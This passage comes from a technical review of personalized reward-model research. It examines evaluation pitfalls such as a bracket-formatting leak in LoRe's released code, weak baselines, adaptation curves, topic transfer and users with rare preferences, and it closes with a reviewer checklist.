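A fair comparison also requires equal tuning effort for every method. Bose and colleagues tuned PAL's number of prototypes but otherwise ran PAL and VPL with the settings from the original PAL and VPL papers. Settings that work well on one dataset can work poorly on another, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one with equal tuning.

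### A formatting leak in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's public code and found that it stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected one as a list. When the program converted both to text for the reward model, the rejected response included the list's brackets and quotation marks. A chosen answer might read `Try the soup.` and a rejected one `['Try the salad.']`.

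A model can identify the chosen response from the brackets alone. The test pairs had the same fault, so holding them out of training did not remove the problem. All of LoRe's components converged on a single direction, which detected the brackets. Another 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns had no rejected response, and the code used an empty pair of brackets in its place.

After Eldagla and colleagues gave both responses the same format and discarded the empty ones, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, level with the base reward model's. They also cite private correspondence with the LoRe team indicating that the preprocessing bug affected the published accuracies.

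Eldagla and colleagues got the 0.98 from the released code; it is not a published LoRe result. The published PRISM figure is much lower, at 71.0%. They don't say how much the bug contributed to that figure, so we can't correct it by subtracting 39 points or replacing it with 0.59. We can safely conclude only that the published accuracies are unreliable by an unknown amount.

The leak alone doesn't explain LoRe's published advantage over the shared model, because the brackets give the same clue for every user and a shared model can use it just as well. If both models had fully learned the clue, both would have scored close to 100%. The leak could still produce a gap if one model learned the clue faster or trained for longer, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

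A second fault in the released LoRe code gave it the wrong reference model. LoRe can penalize components for departing from an existing reward model, and it also compares its accuracy with that model's. The code should have loaded the layer that computes the existing model's reward, but it dropped that layer and used a column from an internal layer instead. Eldagla and colleagues corrected this before making their own comparisons. A reported improvement over the base model is meaningless if the reference model is wrong, even when the rest of the code works.

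An accuracy of 98% should itself have been a warning, because it is far above any plausible noise ceiling for people's choices. Reviewers can look for leaks of this kind by printing a few pairs exactly as the model receives them, and by training a simple classifier on punctuation and length alone. If the classifier predicts far more choices than people's known taste for length or layout would explain, the data probably contains a leak.

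Leaks can also come from the way researchers produce the rejected responses. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which the preferred response is the title an author gave their own paper. At first a language model wrote the rejected titles, but simple linear classifiers could detect its writing, so the researchers switched to titles that people had written for papers with similar abstracts. This removes the machine-written clue, but a title from another paper may still fit the abstract less well, and a model could reject it for that reason without using any information about the author's taste.

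### The same comparison in other hands

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated LoRe's experiments on PRISM and TLDR with the same kinds of split, again averaging over 20 random divisions of the users. Rezk and colleagues ran several personalized methods on the same two datasets with smaller reward models, and measured accuracy only on new users. The table shows the accuracy of the shared model and LoRe in all three papers, in percent.

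| Data and source | Shared model | LoRe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 62.5 | 71.0 | +8.5 |
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | 64.4 | 63.0 | −1.4 |
| PRISM, Rezk and colleagues | 77.94 | 65.95 | −11.99 |
| TLDR, 100 pairs per worker, Bose and colleagues | 60.0 | 65.6 | +5.6 |
| TLDR, 100 pairs per worker, Cai and colleagues | 67.8 | 68.3 | +0.5 |
| TLDR, 150 pairs per worker, Bose and colleagues | 63.7 | 66.5 | +2.8 |
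| TLDR, 150 pairs per worker, Cai and colleagues | 68.1 | 68.6 | +0.5 |
| TLDR, Rezk and colleagues | 73.67 | 82.56 | +8.89 |

Cai and colleagues trained the shared model on 100 TLDR pairs per worker, and it scored 67.8%, higher than LoRe's published score with 150 pairs. Nearly all of LoRe's TLDR advantage disappears against this stronger baseline, and the remaining half a point is smaller than the variation between random splits. Cai and colleagues' accuracies are in the sixties and show no sign of a leak like the one in LoRe's released code. They measured 62.6% for the existing reward model on TLDR, while Bose and colleagues reported 56.8%. The wrong reference direction might explain that difference, but neither paper confirms it.

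Meta Reward Modeling, proposed by Cai and colleagues, also gives each user weights on shared components, but it learns starting weights that should need only one small adjustment to suit any user. Its headline result on PRISM is 65.3%, against 64.4% for the shared model, but it used a newer embedding model than most baselines did. With the older embeddings, the method scored 64.9%, a gain of half a point. Cai and colleagues call their improvements statistically significant, but the 20 splits reuse the same people, which makes such tests too optimistic.

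It's also unclear whether the remaining half point comes from individual tastes. Accuracy rose only slightly when Cai and colleagues went from one component to two, and adding more brought no noticeable gain. With one component, a user's weight can only keep or reverse the common ranking, so most of the method's accuracy must come from what users share. A developer could measure the contribution of individual tastes by comparing accuracy under personalized weights with accuracy when every user stays at the common starting weights.

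Rezk and colleagues found that their shared model beat all seven personalized variants on PRISM. PReF came closest with 74.34%, followed by PAL with 70.74%. Kang cites this paper as a reason for calling the evidence on personalization mixed. But Rezk and colleagues also trained a second shared model, which averages a reward over all the words in a response instead of reading it off at the end. It scored 62.11%, and five of the seven personalized variants beat it. If this had been the only shared model in the comparison, personalization would have appeared to work on PRISM, with PReF gaining 12 points.

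On TLDR, Rezk and colleagues found that personalization beat even the stronger baseline, with PAL scoring 87.00% and LoRe 82.56%, compared with 73.67% for the shared model. They describe these preferences as "binary stylistic preferences", and the accuracies are far above the 66% to 69% that LoRe reached on the workers' choices in the other two papers. A reader should find out how the labels were made before counting this result as evidence about real people. If each user prefers one of two opposite styles, a single signed dimension would be enough, and the task would resemble Attributes.

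Method rankings also change from paper to paper. PAL was last by a wide margin on Attributes and first on this version of TLDR. PReF was the best personalized method on PRISM but fell below the shared model on TLDR. A method's result on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

### From predicted choices to better answers

Users see a model's answers and not its reward predictions. To test whether one leads to the other, Rezk and colleagues used reward-guided decoding, which lets a reward model steer a language model as it writes. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

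$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model's probability for the token, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the user's reward. The researchers then measured what they call policy accuracy, which is how often this combined score, summed over a whole response, was higher for the response the user preferred.

On TLDR, LoRe's policy accuracy was about 81%, nearly as high as its reward accuracy. But a method that trains a small separate network for each user had 77% reward accuracy and only 50% to 55% policy accuracy, below the 62% to 65% that the language model reached with no reward. Across methods, the rank correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings. One likely reason is that most reward models are trained to judge complete responses, but guided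 decoding uses them to score unfinished ones.

On the paper-title dataset, Rezk and colleagues found that methods whose reward accuracies differed by 20 points produced titles of almost the same quality, measured by overlap with the author's real title. At 7 billion parameters, a much simpler method, which finds relevant examples of the user's past preferences and puts them in the prompt, beat the best reward method by about three points on this measure. Overlap is an imperfect measure because an author might like another title just as well, but it avoids using a reward model to grade its own output.

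A personalized system can also perform well for reasons other than its fitted weights. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested how well methods including LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL pick the best of 64 candidate texts for a user. Giving each user another user's fitted parameters or examples changed the quality of the selected text by at most 0.0008, on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1. The language model had already seen the user's profile when it wrote the candidates, and the paper suggests that the personalization happened then. The training labels also came from word overlap rather than people's choices, so this result is more about imitating a user's writing than about preference.

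### Disagreement and the cost to safety

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets, after first measuring how much the users in each dataset disagree. A pair of responses counts as controversial if any user's preference differs from the others', and as highly controversial if at least 30% of users differ from the majority.

| Dataset | Users | Controversial pairs | Highly controversial pairs | Users' agreement with the majority vote |
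|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TLDR | 5 real workers | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

P-SOUPS gives its users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so by design they disagree almost completely and their preferences have three dimensions. Personalization helped most on this dataset, and the accuracies of different methods were up to 36% apart. On TLDR, the only dataset with real people, all but one of the other methods performed about as well as the shared model.

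The noise ceiling helps explain the small differences on TLDR. Dong and colleagues guess that people's consistency is at most 0.9. If so, personalization could add only a few points to the accuracy of a model that always predicted the TLDR majority correctly. The agreement figures slightly overstate the consensus because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five workers choosing at random would each agree with the majority 69% of the time.

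Average accuracy also hid the shared model's poor predictions for one user with unusual tastes. This user, one of the eight reward models that serve as users in PersonalLLM, agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model for that user solved the problem, while the method with the best average accuracy only partly solved it. That method, which learns from all users together, beat separate models by up to 6% overall. Separate models are a strong baseline here because each user had tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than a real person will give.

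Dong and colleagues took a reward model trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, its accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after fine-tuning on P-SOUPS or PersonalLLM. Accuracy stayed about the same after fine-tuning on TLDR, where there was also little to gain from personalization.

The 20% loss is measured against the model before fine-tuning, so some of it may come from fine-tuning on a narrow set of synthetic preferences rather than from personalization. Fine-tuning a shared model on the same pairs would separate the two effects. The loss is also in how a reward model ranks responses, and a language model trained on those rewards might lose more or less safety.

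### A checklist for reviewers

1. Find out who made each choice, even if the dataset has a familiar name. If a program made the choices, count the dimensions built into it and treat the result as a test of the method.
2. Check whether the test users have tastes that no training user had, or only new combinations of old ones.
3. Look for a shared model with the same embeddings, the same training pairs and as much tuning as the personalized model. If the paper includes several shared models, use the best one on validation data.
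4. Ask for the accuracy with average weights and with another user's weights. Without these figures, the gain could come from any difference between the two models.
5. Compare the gain with the number of answers per user. A large gain from three or four answers needs an explanation, and so does an accuracy above any plausible noise ceiling.
6. Print some pairs exactly as the model receives them, and run the punctuation-and-length classifier.
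7. Confirm that the test prompts and conversations are absent from training, and that the researchers chose $K$, the penalties and the length of training without looking at test results.
8. Count the people. An error bar over random splits of the same 40 workers doesn't show how the result would change with 40 other workers.
9. If the paper claims better answers, check whether real users judged them, and whether the comparison includes a prompt containing the user's past choices.
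10. Compare safety and reasoning scores with those of a shared model that had the same amount of fine-tuning.

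## Testing the dimensions on new users and new tasks

A basis can predict well for the users who supplied its training data and still fail for new users, or for the same users on a different subject. These are failures of claims (b) and (c), and a random split of comparisons can't detect them.

### Adaptation curves

To test claim (b), a developer learns the basis and the population direction from one set of users, freezes both, and treats the remaining users as new. The developer estimates each new user's weights from 5 comparisons, then from 10, 25 and 50, and each time measures accuracy on a fixed test set of that user's other comparisons. The developer then plots average accuracy against the number of comparisons, which gives an adaptation curve, and compares the curve with the population direction's accuracy on the same test sets.

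The same users should appear at every point on the curve. If people with only ten comparisons drop out at the 25-comparison point, accuracy may change because of who is left. The developer should also set the penalty on individual weights in advance, by treating some of the training users as new.

A rough calculation shows what shapes to expect. Suppose the population's reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier estimate for Community Alignment. Suppose users also differ in how much they value four other qualities, where each quality is scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the approximate accuracy in percent.

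| Comparisons from each new user | Full basis, good penalty | Full basis, no penalty | Basis lacks two of the four qualities, good penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (population direction) | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 67 | 63 | 66 |
| 10 | 68 | 66 | 66 |
| 25 | 69 | 69 | 67 |
| 50 | 70 | 70 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 72 | 72 | 69 |

Without a penalty, five comparisons give worse predictions than none, because the fitted weights mostly reflect noise. A good penalty prevents this drop in accuracy on average. A drop at small samples therefore suggests that the penalty is too weak for so few comparisons, and users may still have individual tastes. A curve that stays at the population direction's level even at 50 comparisons is stronger evidence against personalization. When Eldagla and colleagues ran this test, individual weights did not beat the population direction at any of the four sample sizes.

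In the last column, part of each user's taste lies outside the span, so the curve levels off early. A low noise ceiling produces the same shape, but the developer can estimate the ceiling by repeating questions. The developer can also re-estimate the training users' weights from 50 comparisons each, on prompts not used in training. If the training users then reach 70% and the new users only 68%, the basis probably lacks something that the new users care about. Bose and colleagues report accuracy separately for seen and unseen users, but that comparison tests the basis only if both groups supply the same number of answers.

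If both groups level off at the same point, the basis may lack a quality that matters to everyone. If the developer suspects that the missing quality is humour, for example, they can add a humour score as an extra component and see whether the curve rises.

### Leaving out a whole group

An average curve can look good even if the basis fails completely for one user in twenty. A random split of users also tests only whether the basis works for more people of the same kind. For example, *PEBS* (2026), which calibrates a reward model to individual raters, trained on 1,113 PRISM participants and held out another 278 in a stratified split. Stratification makes the two sets similar, but a company that launches its product in a new country will get users who differ from its existing ones.

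The developer can simulate new users from an unfamiliar group by leaving one group, such as a country, religion or age band, out of training. PRISM records 24 demographic characteristics of its participants, which allows many such tests, but most countries have too few participants to test separately.

The test needs a comparison with a basis learned partly from the group in question. Suppose a dataset has 200 users over 60 and 800 younger ones. The developer learns one basis from 600 younger users and another from 480 younger and 120 older users, keeping the sample size equal, then tests both on the remaining 80 older users. If individual weights add three points with the mixed basis but only one with the younger users' basis, the younger users' basis lacks a dimension needed to describe older users' preferences. If the population direction from the younger users predicts worse than the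 mixed one, the preferences shared within each group also differ, and retraining the shared model may be enough. The prompts should cover similar topics in both groups.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the population direction carried over to new users and to a different study. They first split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's held-out choices, almost the same as the 67.2% predicted by the second half's own direction. They then applied a direction fitted to PRISM to their sample of 200 Community Alignment users. It predicted 59.8% of choices, compared with 63.6% for the original Skywork reward and 70.5% for a direction fitted to Community Alignment. So the population direction carried over to new users from the same study but not to a different study. We can't attribute the second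 result to the users alone, because the prompts and responses also differed. PRISM, for instance, limited responses to 50 words.

The split-half check also shows why developers should compare predictions rather than directions. The two halves' scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, even though their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. The cosine similarity alone could suggest that the two groups had different tastes.

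### A basis from simulated users, tested on volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues tested on 28 volunteers a basis learned only from the simulated users of the Attributes dataset. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts, each with two responses. The system chose the first 15 comparisons to learn the volunteer's weights, and the last 15 used random prompts for evaluation. Volunteers did not know about this split.

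The evaluation compared GPT-4o's default answer with a personalized revision of it. To personalize the answer, the system asked GPT-4o for many revisions, each with a random pair of traits such as "concise" and "humorous", and picked the one with the highest reward under the volunteer's weights. The personalized answers had a win rate of 67% (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

Answers adjusted to tastes that the volunteers shared could also have beaten the default. The volunteers quite likely did share tastes, because they were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering.

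The benefit seems to have varied a lot between volunteers. If the researchers computed the interval from the volunteers' individual win rates, those rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points, while chance would produce only about 12 with 15 comparisons each. The paper's histogram, which counts 25 participants instead of 28, also shows that some people nearly always preferred the personalized answer and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of attributes may have lacked anything that mattered to the indifferent group, which would be a failure of the span. But uneven benefits don't prove that the individual weights worked, because giving everyone concise answers would also please some people more than others.

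The study did not include answers picked with another volunteer's weights as a control, though a study of about the same size could have. If each volunteer chose 15 times between an answer picked with their own weights and one picked with someone else's, about 30 volunteers would be enough to detect an average win rate of 60% for their own weights. This assumes that true win rates vary between volunteers with a standard deviation of 15 points.

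The study also relied on well-chosen questions. In a separate experiment on simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same performance with 15 chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones, partly because chosen questions can offer more extreme contrasts. When a user's weight on a component is near zero, a pair whose scores on that component differ by two points gives four times as much information about the weight as a pair whose scores differ by one.

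Choosing questions this way lets the system learn a user's preferences from fewer answers, but only those preferences that lie within the span of the basis. The system will never ask Farah about jokes if no component measures humour. A deployed system should therefore also ask some random questions, to reveal tastes the basis doesn't capture and to measure accuracy on ordinary prompts.

### Reward models as new users

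In the Attributes experiments, every test user was a new combination of known tastes. Barreto and colleagues also tested users who might not be such combinations, using existing reward models as the users, eight on the UltraFeedback dataset and ten on PersonalLLM. In each round they left out one reward model, learned features from the others, and estimated the left-out model's weights on those features from 50 comparisons. In most cases, the individual weights matched or significantly beat a single shared model.

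The selection of examples favours this outcome, because the researchers discarded those on which the reward models largely agreed. With eight models, this filter left only splits of 5–3 and 4–4. Suppose a shared model perfectly predicts the majority view of the seven training models. On a 5–3 split, it is right for five of the eight left-out models, or 62.5%. On a 4–4 split, leaving out any model puts that model's side in a 3–4 minority, so the shared model is always wrong. A real shared model won't follow the majority this closely, but the filter still puts it at a disadvantage it wouldn't have on ordinary prompts.

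Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals, because each reward model averages many people's preferences and so smooths out their differences. But real people are much less consistent than a reward model, which makes their weights harder to estimate, so the advantage could equally be smaller.

A flat adaptation curve can also result from poor features. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, weights on features learned without user identities did not improve on the shared model. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with ten of a new user's comparisons, were no more accurate than chance. Those models date from 2024, and the simulated tastes included odd ones such as liking adverbs, so today's models might do better with more natural preferences.

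### Fitting weights on one topic and predicting on another

To test claim (c), the developer needs users who made enough choices on two topics, say coding and health. For the health questions, the developer compares three predictions: one with weights fitted to the user's coding choices, one with weights fitted to the same number of the user's other health choices, and one with the population direction. If their accuracies are $A_{\text{across}}$, $A_{\text{within}}$ and $A_{\text{pop}}$, the share of the individual gain that transfers is

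$$\frac{A_{\text{across}} - A_{\text{pop}}}{A_{\text{within}} - A_{\text{pop}}}$$

If the population direction scores 65%, the coding weights 66% and the health weights 69%, a quarter of the gain transfers, because the coding weights improve on the population direction by one point and the health weights by four. This share is meaningful only if the health weights' gain is clearly above zero, since otherwise there is no individual gain to transfer.

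Now suppose Gita wants short answers to coding questions and detailed answers to health questions. The responses in each pair differ only in length, by one point, and her weight on length is −2 for coding and 1 for health. The average user has a weight of 0.5 on both topics. A positive average is realistic, since *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that only 9% of users prefer shorter responses overall. The table shows how often each weight predicts Gita's choice.

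| Weight on length | Coding | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Population direction (0.5) | 12% | 73% |
| Fitted to her coding choices (−2) | 88% | 27% |
| Fitted to her health choices (1) | 12% | 73% |
| Fitted to both together (−0.3) | 88% | 27% |

The last row is the most dangerous in practice. On a random split with equal numbers of questions from both topics, the combined weight predicts 58% of her choices, while the population direction predicts only 42%. Personalization appears to work well, even though the system now gives her the wrong kind of health answer most of the time. Reporting accuracy by topic would expose the problem.

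As with Elif, adding a component can solve the problem, in this case "length on health questions". Gita's weights are then −2 for length and 3 for the new component, which add up to 1 on health questions. But only her choices on health questions contain information about the second weight.

If everybody wants more detail about health, the extra individual weight is unnecessary. The model can instead let the weights depend on the prompt:

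$$w_u(x) = w_u + s(x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is a shift that all users share. With a shift of 0 for coding and 3 for health, a single weight of −2 describes Gita in both topics. A developer should fit a separate population direction for each topic before testing for transfer. Otherwise the shared shift looks like a failure of the individual weights to transfer.

The developer can also check whether users keep their relative positions from topic to topic. Noise in the estimated weights makes tastes look less stable than they are, but the developer can correct for this by splitting each user's comparisons on each topic into halves and estimating weights from each half. Suppose that, for one component, the weights from the two halves correlate at 0.5 within coding and at 0.5 within health, while the weights from a coding half and a health half correlate at 0.3. Dividing 0.3 by $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}$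 gives an estimate of 0.6 for the correlation between users' true weights on the two topics.

### Learning weights that depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train a model whose weights change with the prompt. They learn $K$ reward functions and a small network, the router, which gives each one a share $\pi_k(x)$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

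The mixture averages probabilities, whereas the weighted sum averages rewards. Suppose there are two equally weighted reward functions, and one scores the first response 3 points above the second while the other scores it 1 point below. The mixture then gives a 61% probability that the user prefers the first response, and the weighted sum gives 73%. In a second stage, the router also takes a description of what the user wants as input, and it learns from 50 labelled examples for each kind of description.

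The "users" in these experiments are rating criteria, such as clarity, humor and factual accuracy. The table shows average accuracy in percent on nine criteria from the RPR dataset, after training on three datasets.

| Training data | Single reward | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | 65.9 | 78.4 | 82.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| preference-700K | 80.0 | 79.0 | 81.1 |

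The 16-point gain over a single reward in the first row is misleading because the single reward had to learn from contradictory labels. For training, Shen and colleagues removed the RPR pairs on which all criteria agreed and pooled the rest. A single reward trained on the large general dataset preference-700K scored 80.0% on the same test, and MiCRo beat it by only one point. The comparison with fixed weights is fairer and shows a gain of two to four points.

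So some evidence suggests that prompt-dependent weights help when the prompt describes the user's wishes. Gita's case is harder, because nobody tells the system that she wants detail on health questions. It would have to learn this from her choices. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on stated and partly synthetic context, whereas real users often leave their intentions implicit.

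### What is known about transfer in real people

Few published studies test claim (c) directly, and none seems to fit reward weights to individual people's choices on one topic and then compare them, on another topic, with both weights fitted to that topic and the population direction. Community Alignment has enough choices per person for a first attempt. The finding that GPT-4o's 21 categories of reasons apply across topics doesn't test the claim, since a reason can be common on every topic even if each person's weight on it changes.

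Some indirect evidence suggests that information about a person partly transfers from one subject to another. In *HugAgent* (2025), GPT-4o predicted the opinions of four people on subjects such as healthcare, surveillance and zoning. For every person, in all five runs, their statements about the same subject helped most, but their statements about another subject also helped. However, the five runs covered the same four people, and if statements about another subject were useless, all four people would still show an improvement by chance one time in 16. The test would also need a control with another person's statements to show that the useful information was specific to each person.

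*JARVIS-Bench* (2026) removes one domain at a time from records of real users' daily lives. Removing leisure events lowered the accuracy of three GPT-5 models on leisure questions by 12.8 points on average, the largest loss for any combination of removed domain and question domain. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), written summaries of users transferred between domains better than the alternatives tested. Both studies concern what a language model can infer from text about a person, which may transfer better or worse than a few numerical weights.

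People consider most facts about a user irrelevant to a given request. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues paired 41 prompts with attributes inferred from real users' conversations. Human annotators judged about 20% of the attributes relevant to the prompt, while language models labeled 40% to 60% relevant. Among the inferred attributes that annotators had marked as uncertain, the most common fault was overgeneralization. For example, one model inferred from a single translation request that a user was learning French. Applying the same weights to every prompt risks overgeneralizing in a similar way, unless the components become inactive on prompts where they don't matter.

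*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results by domain. It contains 2,830 questions in three domains, each question from a different user. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that met the user's personal requirements and one that avoided them. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model preferred the first response.

| Reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
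|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary shared model | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| PAL | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |

VPL is about ten points better than the shared model on lifestyle and one point worse on arts, so a result from one domain is a poor guide to another. But these differences are weak evidence about individual tastes, because the models received no information about the user in this comparison. They could beat chance without it because personal requirements overlap with general quality. Human raters also rated the rejected responses less helpful, averaging 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test whether a user's weights transfer to other questions.

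Ma and colleagues tried adding each user's past questions. Putting them directly into the input lowered accuracy. When a trained model first turned the history into predicted requirements for the current question, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without any history. This suggests that a user's history helps only after a model has worked out which parts apply. The predicted requirements may also describe what anyone would want from that question. Swapping histories between users would show how much of the gain depends on the user's own history.

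### Stability over time

A user's weights must also stay valid over time. *DRACULA* (2026) asked 18 people which actions they wanted a research assistant to take, and five months later asked them again about four of their own queries. Their new selections matched the old ones with an F1 score of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 predicted the original selections about as well (0.66) using each person's history.

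Individual scores varied widely around the average, from 0.43 to 0.95, but they are imprecise because each is based on only four queries. Some people had stable preferences that GPT-5 failed to predict, so better personalization could help them. Others changed their minds for a reason, such as one participant who dropped an action because they were now "interested in solutions, not new insights". A system could handle such a change by discounting old answers, but it would then have even fewer answers for estimating the weights.

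Users' judgements can also change within a much shorter time. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants rated a language model's responses immediately and again after acting on them. They often revised their ratings, especially for accuracy and relevance. Weights fitted to immediate choices may therefore predict a user's first impression better than their later opinion of the same response.

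## When the assumption fails: consequences and alternatives

A developer can't tell from poor accuracy alone what to change. The basis may lack a dimension, users may have given too few answers, their tastes may shift with the prompt, or they may have no stable individual tastes. The remedies conflict, since adding dimensions fixes a gap in the basis but makes a shortage of answers worse.

### What a missing dimension costs

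Take one user and let $g$ be the true difference in reward between two responses. Split it into two parts,

$$g = s + e$$

where $s$ is the closest match that any weights on the shared basis can give, and $e$ is the remainder outside the span. Because $s$ is the closest match, $e$ is uncorrelated with it. Let $q$ be the share of the variance of $g$ that lies in $s$.

The developer also has to estimate the weights. Suppose that the $K$ components are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that choices are fairly even. As before, $n$ answers then estimate each weight with an error variance of about $4/n$. The mean squared error of the predicted gap is

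$$\frac{4K}{n} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$$

More answers reduce the error from the weights (the first term) but not the error from the remainder (the second). With five components, $q$ = 0.8 and a variance of 1, both errors are 0.2 after 100 answers. After 1,000 answers, the first falls to 0.02 and the second is still 0.2.

To see what the remainder does to predictions, assume that $s$ and $e$ are normally distributed and the weights are perfect. The model predicts the user's choice from the sign of $s$, while the user follows the sign of $g$. The two have a correlation of $\sqrt q$, and two normal variables with that correlation have the same sign with probability

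$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt q}{\pi}$$

If a system instead uses the reward to pick the best of $N$ responses, its expected gain over a random response is $\sqrt q$ times what a perfect reward would achieve, for any $N$, because the remainder averages zero among the responses the system picks. With 16 responses, a perfect reward gains 1.77 standard deviations on average, and a basis with $q$ = 0.5 gains 1.25.

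| Share of variance inside the span | Noiseless choices predicted | Noisy choices predicted | Share of the attainable best-of-$N$ gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 95% |
| 80% | 85% | 65% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 62% | 71% |
| 20% | 65% | 57% | 45% |

The noisy column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to reward gaps with a standard deviation of 1, which is about the noise level assumed earlier for Community Alignment. On such data, a small drop in held-out accuracy can mean a large loss for the user. A basis that misses half the variance lowers accuracy by only five points but loses 29% of the gain from choosing better responses.

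To estimate $q$ for anyone who has supplied thousands of comparisons, such as a Reddit TLDR worker, a developer can train a separate reward model for that person and measure how much of the variance in its reward gaps the shared components can reproduce. Noise in the separate model makes the estimate too low.

### Users with rare tastes

The value of $q$ differs between users, and the fitting procedure determines whose is low. Suppose 95 users care only about length and five care only about humour, all with weights of 1 or −1. A model with one dimension minimizes its total squared error by using that dimension for length. It then predicts every noiseless choice of the 95 users but does no better than guessing for the other five, so its average accuracy is 97.5%. It would use the dimension for humour only if those five users cared about humour more than about 4.4 times as strongly as the others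 care about length, because a group's influence on the fit grows with its size and the square of its weights. Recruiting more users in the same proportions would not change this result.

Experiments show a similar pattern. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy for users with common and rare preferences on two benchmarks: PersonalLLM, which has simulated users, and DSP, which groups its data by preference style. The reported averages imply that rare preferences made up about 15% of the test data in each.

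| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

GPO predicts a user's choices from embeddings of that user's earlier comparisons, and P-RLHF learns an embedding for each user. On PersonalLLM, VPL and GPO performed worse for minority users than the shared model did. GPO's accuracy for these users was 34%, well below chance, which suggests that it mostly predicted the majority's choice when they wanted the opposite.

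PAFO trains one shared model on everybody, fine-tunes a copy for each group, and then trains a single model to reproduce each copy's predictions on that group's data. It needs group labels only during training. Giving minority data more weight achieves most of PAFO's advantage over the shared model, but it lowers the majority's score on DSP by about two points compared with the shared model. With real users, a developer would first have to find out who belongs to the minority, which takes many answers from each person.

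The evidence on real users is harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues report that on PRISM their method, Meta Reward Modeling, averages 65% accuracy overall but only 38% for the worst-served tenth of users, 43% to 44% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half. They identified these users by their test results, and each user had only about three test conversations. If every user were equally predictable, at 65%, and had ten test comparisons, luck alone would produce averages of 37% for the worst tenth, 44% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half. With 15 comparisons, luck would put the worst tenth at about 43%, so the reported 38% would leave some room for real differences. These figures therefore don't show that a tenth of PRISM's participants have tastes the model can't express.

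*P-GenRM* (2026) avoids this problem by grouping PRISM users with similar preferences before comparing results. A few groups are large and many are small, but its accuracy averaged over groups (65.2%) was almost identical to its accuracy over all samples (65.3%). This is mildly reassuring, although a person with unusual tastes can still end up in a large group.

### When the basis lacks a dimension

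If the basis lacks a dimension that new users need, their adaptation curve levels off below the training users' curve, however many answers they give. The direct remedy is to recruit people with the missing taste and add a component, but this can take a lot of data. For example, if 5% of 1,000 training users share a taste and each supplies 15 comparisons, only 750 comparisons help train the new component, and a reward model normally needs thousands.

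Another option is to drop the fixed basis and let a larger model infer the user's taste from past choices, most simply by putting those choices in the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models trained to work this way use the past choices. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels in a user's past comparisons, so that the comparisons described someone with the opposite taste. Only 14% of the model's initially correct predictions changed.

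The models did use the examples, since including them raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before. That would be the same confusion of taste with topic that affected news histories. The models were small, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may use the labels better. The label swap takes little effort, so any developer who puts past choices in the prompt should run it.

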